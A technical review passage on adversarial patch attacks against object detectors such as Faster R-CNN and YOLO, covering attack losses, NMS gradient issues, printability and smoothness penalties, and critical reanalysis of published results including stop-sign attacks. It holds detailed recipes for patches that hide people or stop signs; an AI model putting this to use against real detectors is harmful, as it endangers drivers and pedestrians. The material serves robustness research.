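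A detector has no single probability to put inside the brackets. Liu and colleagues replaced the log-probability with the loss $L$ that the detector's developers minimised in training, which covers boxes as well as classes. They give two versions of their attack, which they call DPatch:

$$\hat P_u = \arg\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,\hat y,\hat B)\big]$$

$$\hat P_t = \arg\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,y_t,B_t)\big]$$

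Here $s$ is a random shift of the patch. The untargeted patch $\hat P_u$ raises the loss on the true classes $\hat y$ and boxes $\hat B$, so the detector's output moves away from the correct answer in any direction. The targeted patch $\hat P_t$ lowers the loss on a false answer, the class $y_t$ and box $B_t$ that the attacker supplies.

That false answer is a list of five numbers that give the patch's position, its width and height, and the target class. For a patch of 40 by 40 pixels in the top left corner with the target "person", the list is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15]. This list replaces all the correct labels for the photograph, so a street scene with two cars and a cyclist is labelled as containing only one person, in the corner.

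In Faster R-CNN, this label changes which anchors count as objects. The smallest anchors cover 128 by 128 pixels, so even one that contains the whole patch overlaps it with an IoU of only

$$\frac{40^2}{128^2} \approx 0.10.$$

This is far below the usual limit of 0.7, so the patch gets positive anchors only through the rule about the best-fitting anchor. Almost every other anchor in the picture counts as background, including those squarely on the cars. Under the same label, the second stage should classify a proposal that fits the patch as "person" and every other proposal as background. The attack therefore has loss terms for the scores and boxes in both stages.

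A patch can succeed without minimising every part of the loss. When Liu and colleagues trained a patch with the target "bike", the class part of the loss fell to almost zero after about 100,000 iterations, but the box part was still fairly high after 200,000. The detector classified the patch as a bike but drew the box in the wrong place. They reasonably counted this as a success, because they wanted to disable the detector, not make it locate the patch accurately.

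DPatch is less clear about the untargeted version. The formula maximises the loss on the true labels, but the described training procedure uses the same five-number label as the targeted attack, with the class set to 0. The 0 probably stands for background, since "person" has number 15, its place in an alphabetical list of the Pascal VOC classes that starts at 1. In that case, the procedure trains the second stage's output towards "background" everywhere, which is a sensible way to make objects disappear but differs from maximising the loss on the true labels. Lee and Kolter also read DPatch as needing a target label in both versions. Anyone who wants to reproduce the untargeted patch has to choose between the two losses.

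### Raising the loss on the true labels

Lee and Kolter took the untargeted formula at face value. They maximised the detector's loss $J$ on the true labels $y$ and updated the patch $\delta$ by

$$\delta := \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, J(h(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $h$ is the detector and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function throws away the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.

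They tested this on YOLOv3, but the method carries over directly. For Faster R-CNN, Liu, Levine and colleagues used the sum of the detector's four training losses:

$$L = L^{\text{RPN}}_{\text{cls}} + L^{\text{RPN}}_{\text{reg}} + L^{\text{Fast R-CNN}}_{\text{cls}} + L^{\text{Fast R-CNN}}_{\text{reg}}.$$

The first two terms belong to the region proposal network (RPN) and the other two to the second stage. Raising the sum attacks both stages at once, so the attacker doesn't have to decide where the detector is weakest.

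When the attacker maximises the training loss, most of the gradient comes from objects that the patch has already hidden, and little from those it still needs to hide. An anchor labelled as an object contributes $-\log q$ to the loss, where $q$ is its objectness, and this term grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0. For a car that the detector still finds with $q = 0.99$, the loss is 0.01, and its slope with respect to the network's raw score also has magnitude 0.01. For a hidden car with $q = 0.01$, the loss is 4.6 and the slope has magnitude 0.99. Taking the sign of the gradient doesn't fix this, because the contributions of all objects are added together first.

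### Lowering particular scores

An attacker who only wants to hide one kind of object can work on its scores directly. Eykholt and colleagues used

$$J_d(x,y) = \max_{s,\,b}\ P(s,b,y,f(x)),$$

the highest probability that the detector $f$ gives to class $y$, "stop sign", in any box $b$ of any grid cell $s$. The attack minimises this number, so only one box supplies the gradient at each step. While the pattern suppresses that box, the score of a neighbouring one may rise, and the next step then has to deal with the neighbour.

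Their creation attack first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, up to 0.2, and then raises the probability of "stop sign" within that box. Their detector kept boxes whose confidence times class probability exceeded 0.1, so a confidence of 0.2 and a class probability of 50% were just enough. The printed formula doesn't quite match this description, because it becomes constant once the confidence passes 0.2 and would supply no gradient for the second phase.

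Thys and colleagues, who wanted to hide people from YOLOv2, tried minimising the probability of "person", the objectness score, and the product of the two. Minimising the probability of "person" tended to turn the patch into something else, and one patch came to look like a teddy bear, which is also a COCO class. Minimising objectness avoided this. On test images, with the threshold set so that the detector found everyone when there was no patch, it found 87% of people behind a patch of random noise, 78% behind the class-score patch, 39% behind the product patch and 26% behind the objectness patch. This clearly favours minimising objectness, at least for hiding people from YOLOv2, but it does not settle whether to minimise the highest score or an average. For Faster R-CNN, the only hint so far comes from Lu, Sibai and Fabry's stop signs, for which the mean worked slightly better.

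Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, used all the candidate boxes and gave more weight to the ones that mattered:

$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,I} \sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\ 0\}^2.$$

$S_i$ is the raw objectness score of box $i$, positive for "object" and negative for "background", and the average runs over images $I$ and random transformations $\theta$. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a box at 0 adds 1, and a box at −3 adds nothing. Boxes already well below the detection threshold therefore contribute no gradient, whereas the loss on true labels wastes much of its gradient on them. In Faster R-CNN, these scores come from the region proposal network, so the attack targets only the first stage. If it succeeds, the classifier never receives a proposal for the person.

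Lowering the highest objectness score has since become the usual choice, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still uses it, on YOLOv2, to keep its results comparable with older ones. Newer losses mostly add terms. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines average object confidence with a class loss and optimises against two detectors at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) targets confidence, box position and how boxes compete in NMS.

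### Averaging over proposals, and the trouble with NMS

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, designed their attack around Faster R-CNN's second stage. They wanted the detector to label a stop sign as a person or a sports ball, and they solved

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\big(M_t(x,\tanh w),\,y'\big)\right] + c\,\|\tanh w - x_o\|_2^2.$$

$M_t$ places the sign in a background photograph $x$ under a random transformation $t$. $L_i$ is the classification loss of the $i$-th region proposal for the target class $y'$, and the sum averages it over all $m$ proposals. The last term keeps the pattern close to $x_o$, a picture of a normal stop sign. Chen and colleagues set the weight $c$ by hand, between 0.002 and 0.01, and smaller values made the signs look stranger but work better once printed. Their pattern covered the sign's whole red area,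 but a mask inside $M_t$ restricts the same method to a patch.

The list of $m$ proposals depends on the image through NMS, which makes optimisation difficult. Suppose two proposals for the same sign overlap with an IoU of 0.8 and have objectness scores of 0.80 and 0.78. NMS keeps the box with 0.80 and deletes the other. If a small change to the patch lowers the higher score to 0.79, the same box survives, so the gradient through this decision is zero. If the score falls to 0.77, NMS keeps the other box instead. The decision is constant nearly everywhere and changes abruptly elsewhere, so it gives the optimiser no useful gradient. The cut to the 300 best proposals has the same property.

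Chen and colleagues use an approximation. In each iteration, they run the first stage, let it prune the proposals as usual, and record the surviving boxes. They then treat these boxes as fixed while computing the second stage's loss and its gradient. The gradient still reaches the patch through the image features inside each box, but it leaves out how changing the patch would move a box, delete it or bring back a deleted one. After each update, they rerun the first stage to get a new list of boxes, so the error doesn't build up across iterations.

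Ren and colleagues had used the same shortcut to train the detector. Their "approximate joint training" treats proposals as fixed and ignores the gradient through the box coordinates. It gave results close to those of their standard method and took 25% to 50% less time. Chen and colleagues also report that the approximation was good enough to find working patterns.

Even with this approximation, new proposals can replace the ones an attack has fooled, as Xie and colleagues found in their digital attack. Like them, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, attacked a dense set of proposals. They also attacked the first stage, the region proposal network, directly. This is possible because the network produces a score and a box for every anchor before any pruning, and NMS blocks only the gradients of losses computed after it.

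For the first stage they minimised

$$L_{\text{rpn}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathcal{L}(s_i, y_{\text{bg}}) + s_i\,\|d_i - \Delta d_i\|_1\big].$$

The first term pulls each proposal's score $s_i$ towards the value for background, $y_{\text{bg}}$. The second pulls its box coordinates $d_i$ towards a deliberately wrong set $\Delta d_i$, more strongly for boxes that still have a high score. Huang and colleagues used only this loss and a smoothness penalty for up to 100 iterations. They then added losses for the class and box outputs of the second stage and continued until the pattern fooled the detector on 95% of the training images or they reached 2,000 iterations.

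Huang and colleagues argue that attacking the classifier alone does not work well enough, because there are too many proposals to fool at once. Chen and colleagues attacked only the classifier and succeeded. Both findings could be right if the result depends on the object. Chen and colleagues controlled most of the surface of a flat, rigid sign, so almost any box on the sign contained mostly their pattern. Huang and colleagues put patterns on parts of people's clothing, where a box may contain a face, legs and only some of the pattern.

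The table shows which outputs of Faster R-CNN each loss acts on. Two of the losses were originally optimised only on YOLO, so for those it shows where they would act.

| Loss | Optimised on | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: lower the loss on a false label | Faster R-CNN, YOLO | scores and boxes | classes and boxes |
| Lee and Kolter: raise the loss on the true labels | YOLOv3 | scores and boxes | classes and boxes |
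| Eykholt and colleagues: lower the highest "stop sign" score | YOLOv2 | none | classes |
| Wu and colleagues: lower all high objectness scores | Faster R-CNN, YOLO | scores | none |
| Chen and colleagues: average class loss over proposals | Faster R-CNN | none | classes |
| Huang and colleagues: combined losses | Faster R-CNN | scores and boxes | classes and boxes |

Both stages use the same grid of features, so a patch that attacks the classifier may also disturb the proposals. If the loss covers only the second stage, this disturbance is incidental and does not lower the loss.

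### One step by hand

Suppose a patch sits on a stop sign, the attacker's target class is "person", and three proposals remain after pruning. The loss for each proposal is $-\ln$ of its "person" probability. The last column gives the slope of that loss with respect to one colour value, currently 0.95, of a single patch pixel. The slopes are invented for this example.

| Proposal | "Stop sign" | "Person" | Loss | Slope for the pixel |
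|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.36 | +0.3 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.35 | 1.52 | −0.2 |

The average loss is 1.52, and two thirds of it comes from proposal A, the box with the lowest "person" score. The average slope is −0.2, so a brighter pixel lowers the average loss, even though it slightly raises the loss for proposal C. A sign step of 0.1 takes the pixel from 0.95 to 1.05. Image files, screens and printers can't represent that value, so clipping sets it to 1.00, and the pixel changes by only half the intended amount. With Eykholt and colleagues' loss, only proposal A would affect the step, because its "stop sign" score of 0.90 is the highest.

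Without clipping, the pixel's value can reach 1.15 and beyond. The patch then contains impossible colours, and the test measures an attack that nobody could carry out with a real image. Lee and Kolter found this flaw in DPatch, which became far weaker when they added clipping.

Other methods also keep pixel values within the range. Chen and colleagues' formula uses the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh w$, which always lies between −1 and 1, the range their detector uses. The optimiser can therefore change $w$ freely, and the pixel value approaches the limit without crossing it. At a pixel value of 0.95, increasing $w$ by 0.1 raises the value only to about 0.96. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) instead adds a term to the loss that penalises invalid colours.

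### What printing adds

The loop described so far produces a patch for image files. To prepare a patch for printing, researchers extend the random transformations and add penalties to the loss.

**Expectation over Transformation.** Athalye and colleagues introduced EOT for patterns that had to look almost like the original object. Their objective is

$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big],$$

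where $T$ is the set of transformations with their probabilities, $y_t$ is the target class and $d$ measures how different the altered object $x'$ looks from the original $x$. Nobody can compute the average over all possible views exactly. Instead, each step draws a few views at random and uses their average gradient, and over thousands of steps the pattern meets a wide range of conditions. For coloured 3D objects, the team used 40 views per step and, to save time, reused up to 32 of them from the step before.

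The method worked well on a classifier, which labelled a 3D-printed turtle with an optimised surface as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, and as a turtle in only 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. For patches, Brown and colleagues dropped the similarity term and also averaged over background images.

A pattern becomes robust only to changes that the attacker has simulated. Eykholt and colleagues found that their first patterns failed when the sign moved within the picture, so they began to place and rotate the sign at random. Chen and colleagues did not simulate steep viewing angles, and their signs were unreliable at 60 degrees. Thys and colleagues always centred the patch on the person during optimisation, and when it failed to hide someone, it was usually off centre. For printed clothes, Wu and colleagues added random warping that imitates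 crumpled fabric.

Optimising a patch over more varied transformations involves a trade-off. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires larger changes to the object. They could make those changes by letting their patterns become more visible. A patch can already use any colour, so an attacker who wants it to work under more conditions has to make it bigger or accept a lower success rate.

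**Total variation.** This penalty keeps neighbouring pixels similar. Eykholt and colleagues define it as

$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} |p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j}| + |p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j}|,$$

where $i$ and $j$ number the rows and columns of the patch. In a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with a black and white checkerboard, all 180 pairs of neighbours differ by 1, so $TV = 180$. If the left half is black and the right half white, only the 10 pairs along the border differ, and $TV = 10$. From a distance, the camera blends the checkerboard into an even grey, and whatever effect the pattern had is gone, while the two halves remain distinct. Eykholt and colleagues had first used a penalty on the overall size of the changes and got grainy patterns that failed at long range. Total variation increased the distance at which the attack worked.

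Wu and colleagues give a second reason for penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Their patch measures 250 by 150 pixels but appears much smaller in most photographs. If it shrinks to 50 by 30, the image contains 1,500 patch pixels, and linear interpolation computes each from at most four original pixels. At least 31,500 of the 37,500 original pixels then don't affect the image and receive no gradient in that step. A small penalty ties them to their neighbours, so they don't stay at their random starting values. Too strong a penalty would smooth away the pattern, which is presumably why *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* puts a lower bound of 0.1 on the term.

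**Printability.** To keep the patch to printable colours, Thys and colleagues add up the distance from each patch pixel to the nearest colour that the printer can produce:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P}\ \min_{c\in C} |p - c|,$$

where $P$ is the patch and $C$ the set of printable colours. The idea comes from the makers of the eyeglass frames, who printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 colours. Their version multiplied a pixel's distances to all 30. Both versions give zero when the pixel matches a printable colour exactly.

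The penalty does not correct for a printer that turns one printable colour into another. The eyeglass team measured these colour shifts and adjusted the file for them before printing. The colours of Athalye and colleagues' 3D prints varied from one copy to the next, so they included random colour errors among the transformations to make the pattern work despite such errors.

The complete loss for a printed patch is a weighted sum. In Thys and colleagues' version it is

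$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj},$$

where $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score and $L_{tv}$ is a variant of total variation. They found the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial and error. The recipe has changed little since. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* still uses a frozen detector, random changes of scale, rotation and viewpoint, and a weighted sum of an objectness, a smoothness and a colour term.

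### How the loss can fall while the detector still works

A patch can reach a low loss but fail as an attack if the loss doesn't measure the attack's goal. Lee and Kolter noticed this problem in DPatch. In their runs on YOLOv3, the detector often recognised the patch with high confidence but still detected the other objects.

They suspect that the false label is the cause. YOLO assigns each object to one grid cell, and the label contains only the patch, so a single cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch there, most of the loss is gone. The other objects may add a penalty for their objectness scores, but not for their boxes or classes, because the label has none to compare them with. The optimiser can therefore reach a low loss by making the patch conspicuous, without suppressing the detection of other objects. With the true labels, every cell that contains a real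 object contributes to the loss, which is highest when the detector misses every object.

Lee and Kolter didn't test Faster R-CNN, but its training rules allow a rough estimate for the first stage. Take a square car 256 pixels wide, with 13 well-fitting anchors that all have an objectness of 0.99. Each training step samples 256 of about 6,000 usable anchors. Under the false label, the car's anchors are ordinary background, and on average only about 0.55 of the 13 end up in the sample. Each one costs $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$, so leaving the car fully visible adds about

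$$\frac{0.55 \times 4.6}{256} \approx 0.01$$

to the loss. Under the true labels, the same 13 anchors are positive, and the sampling rule includes all of them unless the image has more than 128 positive anchors. Hiding the car then changes the loss by about $13 \times 4.6/256 \approx 0.23$, more than twenty times as much.

Anchors that fit the car less well also count as background under the false label, which narrows this difference somewhat. The second stage may narrow it further. If a proposal on the car enters the training sample at that stage, its target class under the false label is background, so the loss stays high as long as the classifier classifies it as a car.

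## How much do patches degrade Faster R-CNN when pasted into digital images?

By that estimate, DPatch's false label should do little to make the first stage of Faster R-CNN miss a car. But in 2018, Liu and colleagues reported that pasting a 20-by-20-pixel patch into the corner of every test photograph left the detector with almost no accuracy. Later papers still quote their figures, even though the tables contain errors and the patches used colours that no image file can store.

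### DPatch on Pascal VOC

Liu and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 that scored 75.10 mAP on the VOC 2007 test set without a patch. They optimised their patches against this same detector, so the test was white-box. An untargeted patch reduced mAP to 2.90, and a patch with the target class "tv" reduced it to 0.98. Training took about 200,000 iterations. With the "tv" patch, mAP fell fastest in the first 40,000 and levelled off towards the end. In four example photographs, the detector reported only a television in the corner, with a probability of at least 0.997.

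The table lists the variants they tried. The area shares assume a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a common size in VOC.

| Patch | Side in pixels | Share of image | mAP left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75.10 |
| Untargeted | 40 | 0.85% | 2.90 |
| "tv" | 20 | 0.21% | 0.98 |
| "cow" | 20 | 0.21% | 0.38 |
| "cow" | 40 | 0.85% | 0.36 |
| "cow" | 80 | 3.4% | 0.29 |
| "bike" | 20 | 0.21% | about 25 |
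| "boat" | probably 20 | 0.21% | 33.50 |

The target class made by far the largest difference. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing "cow" or "tv" and note that the box loss converges more easily for "tv" than for "bike". They don't explain why. They give only one result per class, so some of the gap between "cow" and "boat" may come from random variation between runs.

Patch size hardly affected mAP, but the experiment could not have shown much of an effect. The smallest "cow" patch had already reduced mAP to 0.38, so a patch with sixteen times the area could hardly have lowered it further. Repeating the test with the "boat" patch would have been more informative.

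Liu and colleagues tested the effect of position with the weaker "bike" patch. A version fixed in the corner reduced mAP to 25.14, and a version trained and tested at random positions reduced it to 25.51. No class score differed by more than one point, which is surprisingly close for two patches trained separately. They conclude that an attacker can put the patch anywhere. This is reasonable for the average over thousands of photographs, but position may still matter within a given photograph or for other kinds of patch.

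Liu and colleagues also mapped where the region proposals fell across the test set. The proposals were spread fairly evenly over the image without a patch, but gathered on the left when the patch was in the top left corner. This is consistent with the idea that a patch can displace real objects from the list of 300 proposals. But the map would look much the same if the patch had instead lowered the objectness of everything else, which is possible in a network as deep as ResNet-101. Liu and colleagues write that the patch occupies all the proposals, but the map shows only that the proposals were concentrated on the patch's side of the image.

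### Errors in the tables

Several of the averages that Liu and colleagues report are wrong. They write that the untargeted patch reduced Faster R-CNN to 0, but their table gives 2.90, which matches the average of its 20 class scores. For the "tv" patch, the table gives 0.98, but the class scores average 1.44. If one of the three scores of 9.09 in that row should have been zero, the average would be 0.99, so a single misprint could explain most of the gap. The class scores for the fixed "bike" patch average 25.41, so the printed 25.14 probably has two digits swapped. For the untargeted patch on YOLO, the table gives 0.00, but the class scores average 3.40, which Lee and Kolter also quote.

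The score of 9.09 comes from the way VOC 2007 computes average precision. The official rule samples precision at eleven levels of recall:

$$AP = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} \ \max_{r' \ge r}\, p(r'),$$

where $p(r')$ is the precision at recall $r'$. If the highest-scoring "person" box in the whole test set is correct, precision at that point is 1 and the first of the eleven terms is 1. If the detector then finds fewer than a tenth of the people, the other ten terms are 0, and AP is 100/11 = 9.09. By Saha and colleagues' count, people appear in 2,097 of the VOC 2007 photographs. A "person" score of 9.09 could therefore mean that the detector found one person correctly in all of them, or nearly a tenth of everyone.

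Three such scores, for dog, person and sofa, account for 1.36 of the 1.44 points in the "tv" row, so the difference between 0.98 and 1.44 has no practical meaning. Neither does the difference between 0.98 for "tv" and 0.38 for "cow", because the detector has virtually stopped working in all of these cases.

The class scores also help determine whether the detector missed the real objects or merely added false ones. Under the fixed "bike" patch, AP for bicycles was 0.03, while AP for the other classes stayed between 9 and 41. Real bicycles appear in about 250 of the roughly 5,000 test photographs. If the detector reports a bicycle with high confidence at the patch in every photograph, the false bicycles outnumber the photographs with real ones by about twenty to one. Bicycle AP would then collapse even if the detector still found every real bicycle.

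That explanation does not work for the other 19 classes, because a patch labelled "bike" adds no false trains or sofas. Scores for those classes fell because the detector missed real objects, gave them the wrong class or drew their boxes badly, perhaps along with some false detections elsewhere in the image. Under the "tv" patch, the scores for nearly all of the other classes fell to almost zero. The patches therefore did impair the detection of real objects, at least with the pixel values that Liu and colleagues used.

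### Patches with impossible colours

Lee and Kolter objected to those pixel values in 2019 because DPatch's training skipped the clipping step. Saha and colleagues also describe them as unconstrained.

Clipping matters because the first layer of a convolutional network computes weighted sums of pixel values. A pixel ten times as bright as white contributes ten times as much to those sums as a white pixel. Without clipping, a tiny patch can therefore affect the network as strongly as a much larger clipped patch.

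Lee and Kolter used YOLOv3 and the COCO dataset to compare DPatch with their own method, which raises the loss on the true labels. The table gives mAP at a confidence threshold of 0.001.

| Attack on YOLOv3 | Unclipped, fixed corner | Clipped, random placement |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPatch | 9.21 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter | 0.25 | 13.8 |

They judged the clipped DPatch "only marginally better than a random image". At a threshold of 0.5, the detector scored 40.9 without a patch, 26.8 with DPatch and 7.2 with their own patch.

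The two columns differ in more than clipping. In the unclipped runs, the patch was always 120 by 120 pixels and sat in the top left corner. In the clipped runs, it varied between 80 and 120 pixels a side, appeared anywhere in the image, and changed in angle and brightness. The rise from 9.21 to 39.6 therefore combines the effects of valid colours and varied conditions, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Both methods in the right-hand column were tested under the same conditions, so comparing them gives good evidence that Lee and Kolter's loss is better for YOLOv3.

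Their own patch may also have caused some of its damage through false detections. It developed zebra stripes, and zebras had the lowest score of any class, at 1.27, while cars had the highest, at 34.69. Mistaking the patch for a zebra in many photographs would lower the zebra score, as with the "bike" patch.

None of these runs used Faster R-CNN. The objection to the unclipped pixels applies to DPatch's results on any detector, but the 39.6 figure is for YOLOv3. Nobody seems to have published the obvious check of retraining the universal DPatch on Faster R-CNN with clipping as the only change.

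The closest results come from Liu, Levine and colleagues, who used strong attacks to test their defence, Segment and Complete. They attacked a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 network on 1,000 COCO photographs. For each photograph, they computed a separate patch at a random position to raise the detector's loss on the true labels, keeping every pixel in the valid range. Without the defence, mAP fell from 49.0 to 19.8 with patches 75 pixels wide, to 14.4 at 100 pixels and to 9.9 at 125 pixels. Those patches cover 1.8%, 3.3% and 5.1% of a typical COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels. On the overhead images in xView, mAP fell from 27.2 to 8.4 with patches 50 pixels wide. Repeating the runs with new random positions changed the averages by about one point.

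Valid patches can therefore severely damage Faster R-CNN's accuracy, but they did much less damage than DPatch. The detector kept 40% of its original score against Liu, Levine and colleagues' smallest patch on COCO, but only 4% against the untargeted DPatch, even though DPatch was smaller and had to work on every photograph. Differences in network, dataset and training time may explain part of the gap, and DPatch's impossible colours are the most likely reason for the rest.

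The same team also tried DPatch's false-label loss on individual photographs. On SSD, a one-stage detector, this lowered mAP from 44.5 to between 21.5 and 12.5, depending on patch size. A momentum-based attack lowered it to between 17.6 and 6.0. The false-label attack was again the weaker one, but it still cut mAP by more than half. It may have done poorly on YOLOv3 because a single patch had to work for all images and positions.

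### Patches made for a single photograph

Liu, Levine and colleagues call their per-image attack "strictly stronger" than a universal one. The reason is simple. If $L(x_i,P)$ is the loss that patch $P$ causes on photograph $x_i$, then over $N$ photographs

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{P} L(x_i,P) \ \ge\ \max_{P} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i,P).$$

On the left, the attacker chooses the best patch for each photograph, instead of using one universal patch for all of them as on the right. This attacker can always reuse the universal patch, so the best result cannot be worse than on the right. The attacker also knows exactly which objects each photograph contains and where the detector draws its boxes.

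The inequality applies to the best possible patches, which a short optimisation may not find. Saha and colleagues' per-image patches lowered YOLOv2's mAP by 20.6 points, and their universal patches, one for each object category, lowered it by the same amount. They trained each per-image patch for at most 250 iterations and the universal patches for far longer.

In *RPAttack*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) report the most extreme per-image result on Faster R-CNN. They hid every object in the VOC 2007 test set from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv4 at once, reducing their Faster R-CNN's mAP from 81.7 to 0. They changed an average of 0.32% of the pixels, or about 600 in a 500-by-375-pixel photograph.

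They found those pixels in stages:

1. Alter everything inside the detected boxes until both detectors find nothing, and record which areas had the largest gradients.
2. Restore the original photograph and alter only thin grids of pixels in the five most sensitive areas.
3. If any detection survives, add another grid after every 100 iterations.
4. Once progress stops, drop the pixels that have changed least, and carry on optimising the others.
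5. At the end, remove every pixel whose change makes no difference to the result.

This last clean-up reduced the share of altered pixels from 0.45% to 0.32%. The whole process has to be repeated for each new photograph.

The attack needs to change very few pixels, but they form fine lines at carefully chosen spots on the objects, so it isn't an adversarial patch in the sense of one confined region. A printed sticker could not reproduce these lines in a moving scene. Huang and colleagues also limited the changes to ten connected regions, using only the VOC photographs with sheep. They still hid 98.4% of objects from Faster R-CNN by changing about 0.6% of the pixels.

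That smaller experiment shows the effect of position more clearly than the "bike" patch does. With 2% of the pixels in at most ten regions, the attack hid 60.4% of objects from Faster R-CNN when the regions were placed at random and 95.0% when the gradients determined their positions. For YOLOv4 the figures were 87.4% and 98.9%. Placement matters when an attacker can adapt it to each photograph, and it mattered more for Faster R-CNN than for YOLOv4.

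Huang and colleagues' comparison adds no independent evidence about DPatch, because their DPatch row repeats the class scores that Liu and colleagues published, including the three values of 9.09. Those scores come from a detector that started at 75.10, not 81.7, and from patches without valid colours.

An attacker can also make per-image patches without gradients. In June 2026, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* described a method that needs only the detector's boxes and scores. It tries random variations of a patch, moves towards those that lower the score of the photograph's most confident class, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. On Faster R-CNN, it succeeded on 89.7% of photographs with a median patch area of 0.92%. An attack counted as successful if it lowered the top class's score by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less, so the detector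 could still report every object of the other classes.

Using a large patch from the start didn't make the attack succeed more often. Patches fixed at 14.8% of the image succeeded on only 79.6% of photographs, although they needed fewer queries to the detector. Some of the supporting numbers look unreliable. The table lists a confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which can't be the average if nine in ten attacks lowered the score by at least 0.25. The column probably shows the remaining score. Two tables also give different median numbers of queries for the same attack, 177 and 8.

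### Universal patches with valid colours

Universal patches that sit on the objects have done less damage to Faster R-CNN in recent tests. When a patch covers part of an object, some of the loss comes from hiding that part, and a plain square would hide it just as well. In April 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* included such plain squares as controls. The researchers optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, clipped its colours, and pasted it onto the centre of each object at a fixed relative size. These are the mAP scores for Faster R-CNN:

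| Patch on each object | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.53 | 41.21 |
| Plain grey | 46.95 | 35.85 |
| Plain white | 45.61 | 32.61 |
| Optimised | 29.27 | 22.69 |

The optimised pattern lowered the detector's score by 16 points more than a white square did on COCO, and by 10 points more on VOC. That is a substantial effect, but the scores stayed far above the near-zero results of DPatch. The table has no row for unpatched photographs, so the effect of the white square is unknown. In Saha and colleagues' tests on YOLOv2, a white square in a corner away from the target objects did not measurably reduce accuracy (76.33 mAP, compared with 76.04 for clean images). Occlusion therefore can't explain the damage from a patch that touches no objects, but it may explain much of the damage from one that covers them.

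The smoothness penalty made the patch more effective even though the patch was never printed in this test. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 29.27 with the penalty and 37.81 without it. The researchers made the patch at 300 by 300 pixels and scaled it to fit each object, so a fine pattern would have blurred away on small objects.

In an August 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues pasted universal patches onto people and measured AP for the "person" class in 11 detectors, using white-box patches for each. Without defenses, Faster R-CNN averaged 46.37, compared with a mean of 30.74 across all the detectors. YOLOv7 scored higher, at 65.14, and a version of the transformer-based DETR scored lowest, at 4.56. Having two stages can't fully explain Faster R-CNN's result, because Mask R-CNN, which adds object outlines to the same design, scored only 28.89.

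These averages include patches designed to look natural, which are much weaker. Across the benchmark, person AP was 73.48 under one such attack, compared with 33.89 under the method of Thys and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of patches used against Faster R-CNN, with an attack called T-SEA. AP was 43.67 with one patch, 41.04 with two and 36.52 with three, so each extra patch lowered it by only a few points.

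Even with valid colours and plain controls, the scores don't measure how many people or cars the detector missed. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes cases where a patch splits the box around an object into several smaller ones. If none of them overlaps the object enough, the scoring rule counts one missed object and several false detections, although the detector still reports something in the right place.

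## Do printed patterns on stop signs fool Faster R-CNN?

Digital tests leave out the printer, the camera and the weather. Researchers have studied their effects mainly with stop signs, which are flat, easy to print and dangerous for a car to miss. In 2018, two groups showed that a printed pattern can keep Faster R-CNN from recognising a stop sign in most video frames. Both got their best results with patterns that covered most or all of the sign. The one pair of small stickers they tried did much worse outdoors.

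### Signs that the detector took for a person

Chen and colleagues attacked a publicly available Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, with access to its weights. They recoloured only the red area of the sign, so that people could still read the white lettering. One sign was meant to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and an untargeted one as anything except a stop sign. They made a strong and a faint version of each.

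Indoors, they photographed every printed sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle. At 5 feet they used five angles, from head-on to 60 degrees, and from 25 to 40 feet they photographed the signs only head-on. They counted every detection with a score of at least 30%, instead of the software's default of 50%, which made the test harder for the attacker because weak "stop sign" boxes also counted. A targeted attack succeeded only if the target class had the highest score of all the labels on the sign. The table gives the results for the strong patterns.

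| Strong pattern | Target label scored highest | "Stop sign" did not score highest | No "stop sign" box at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 13 of 15 (87%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
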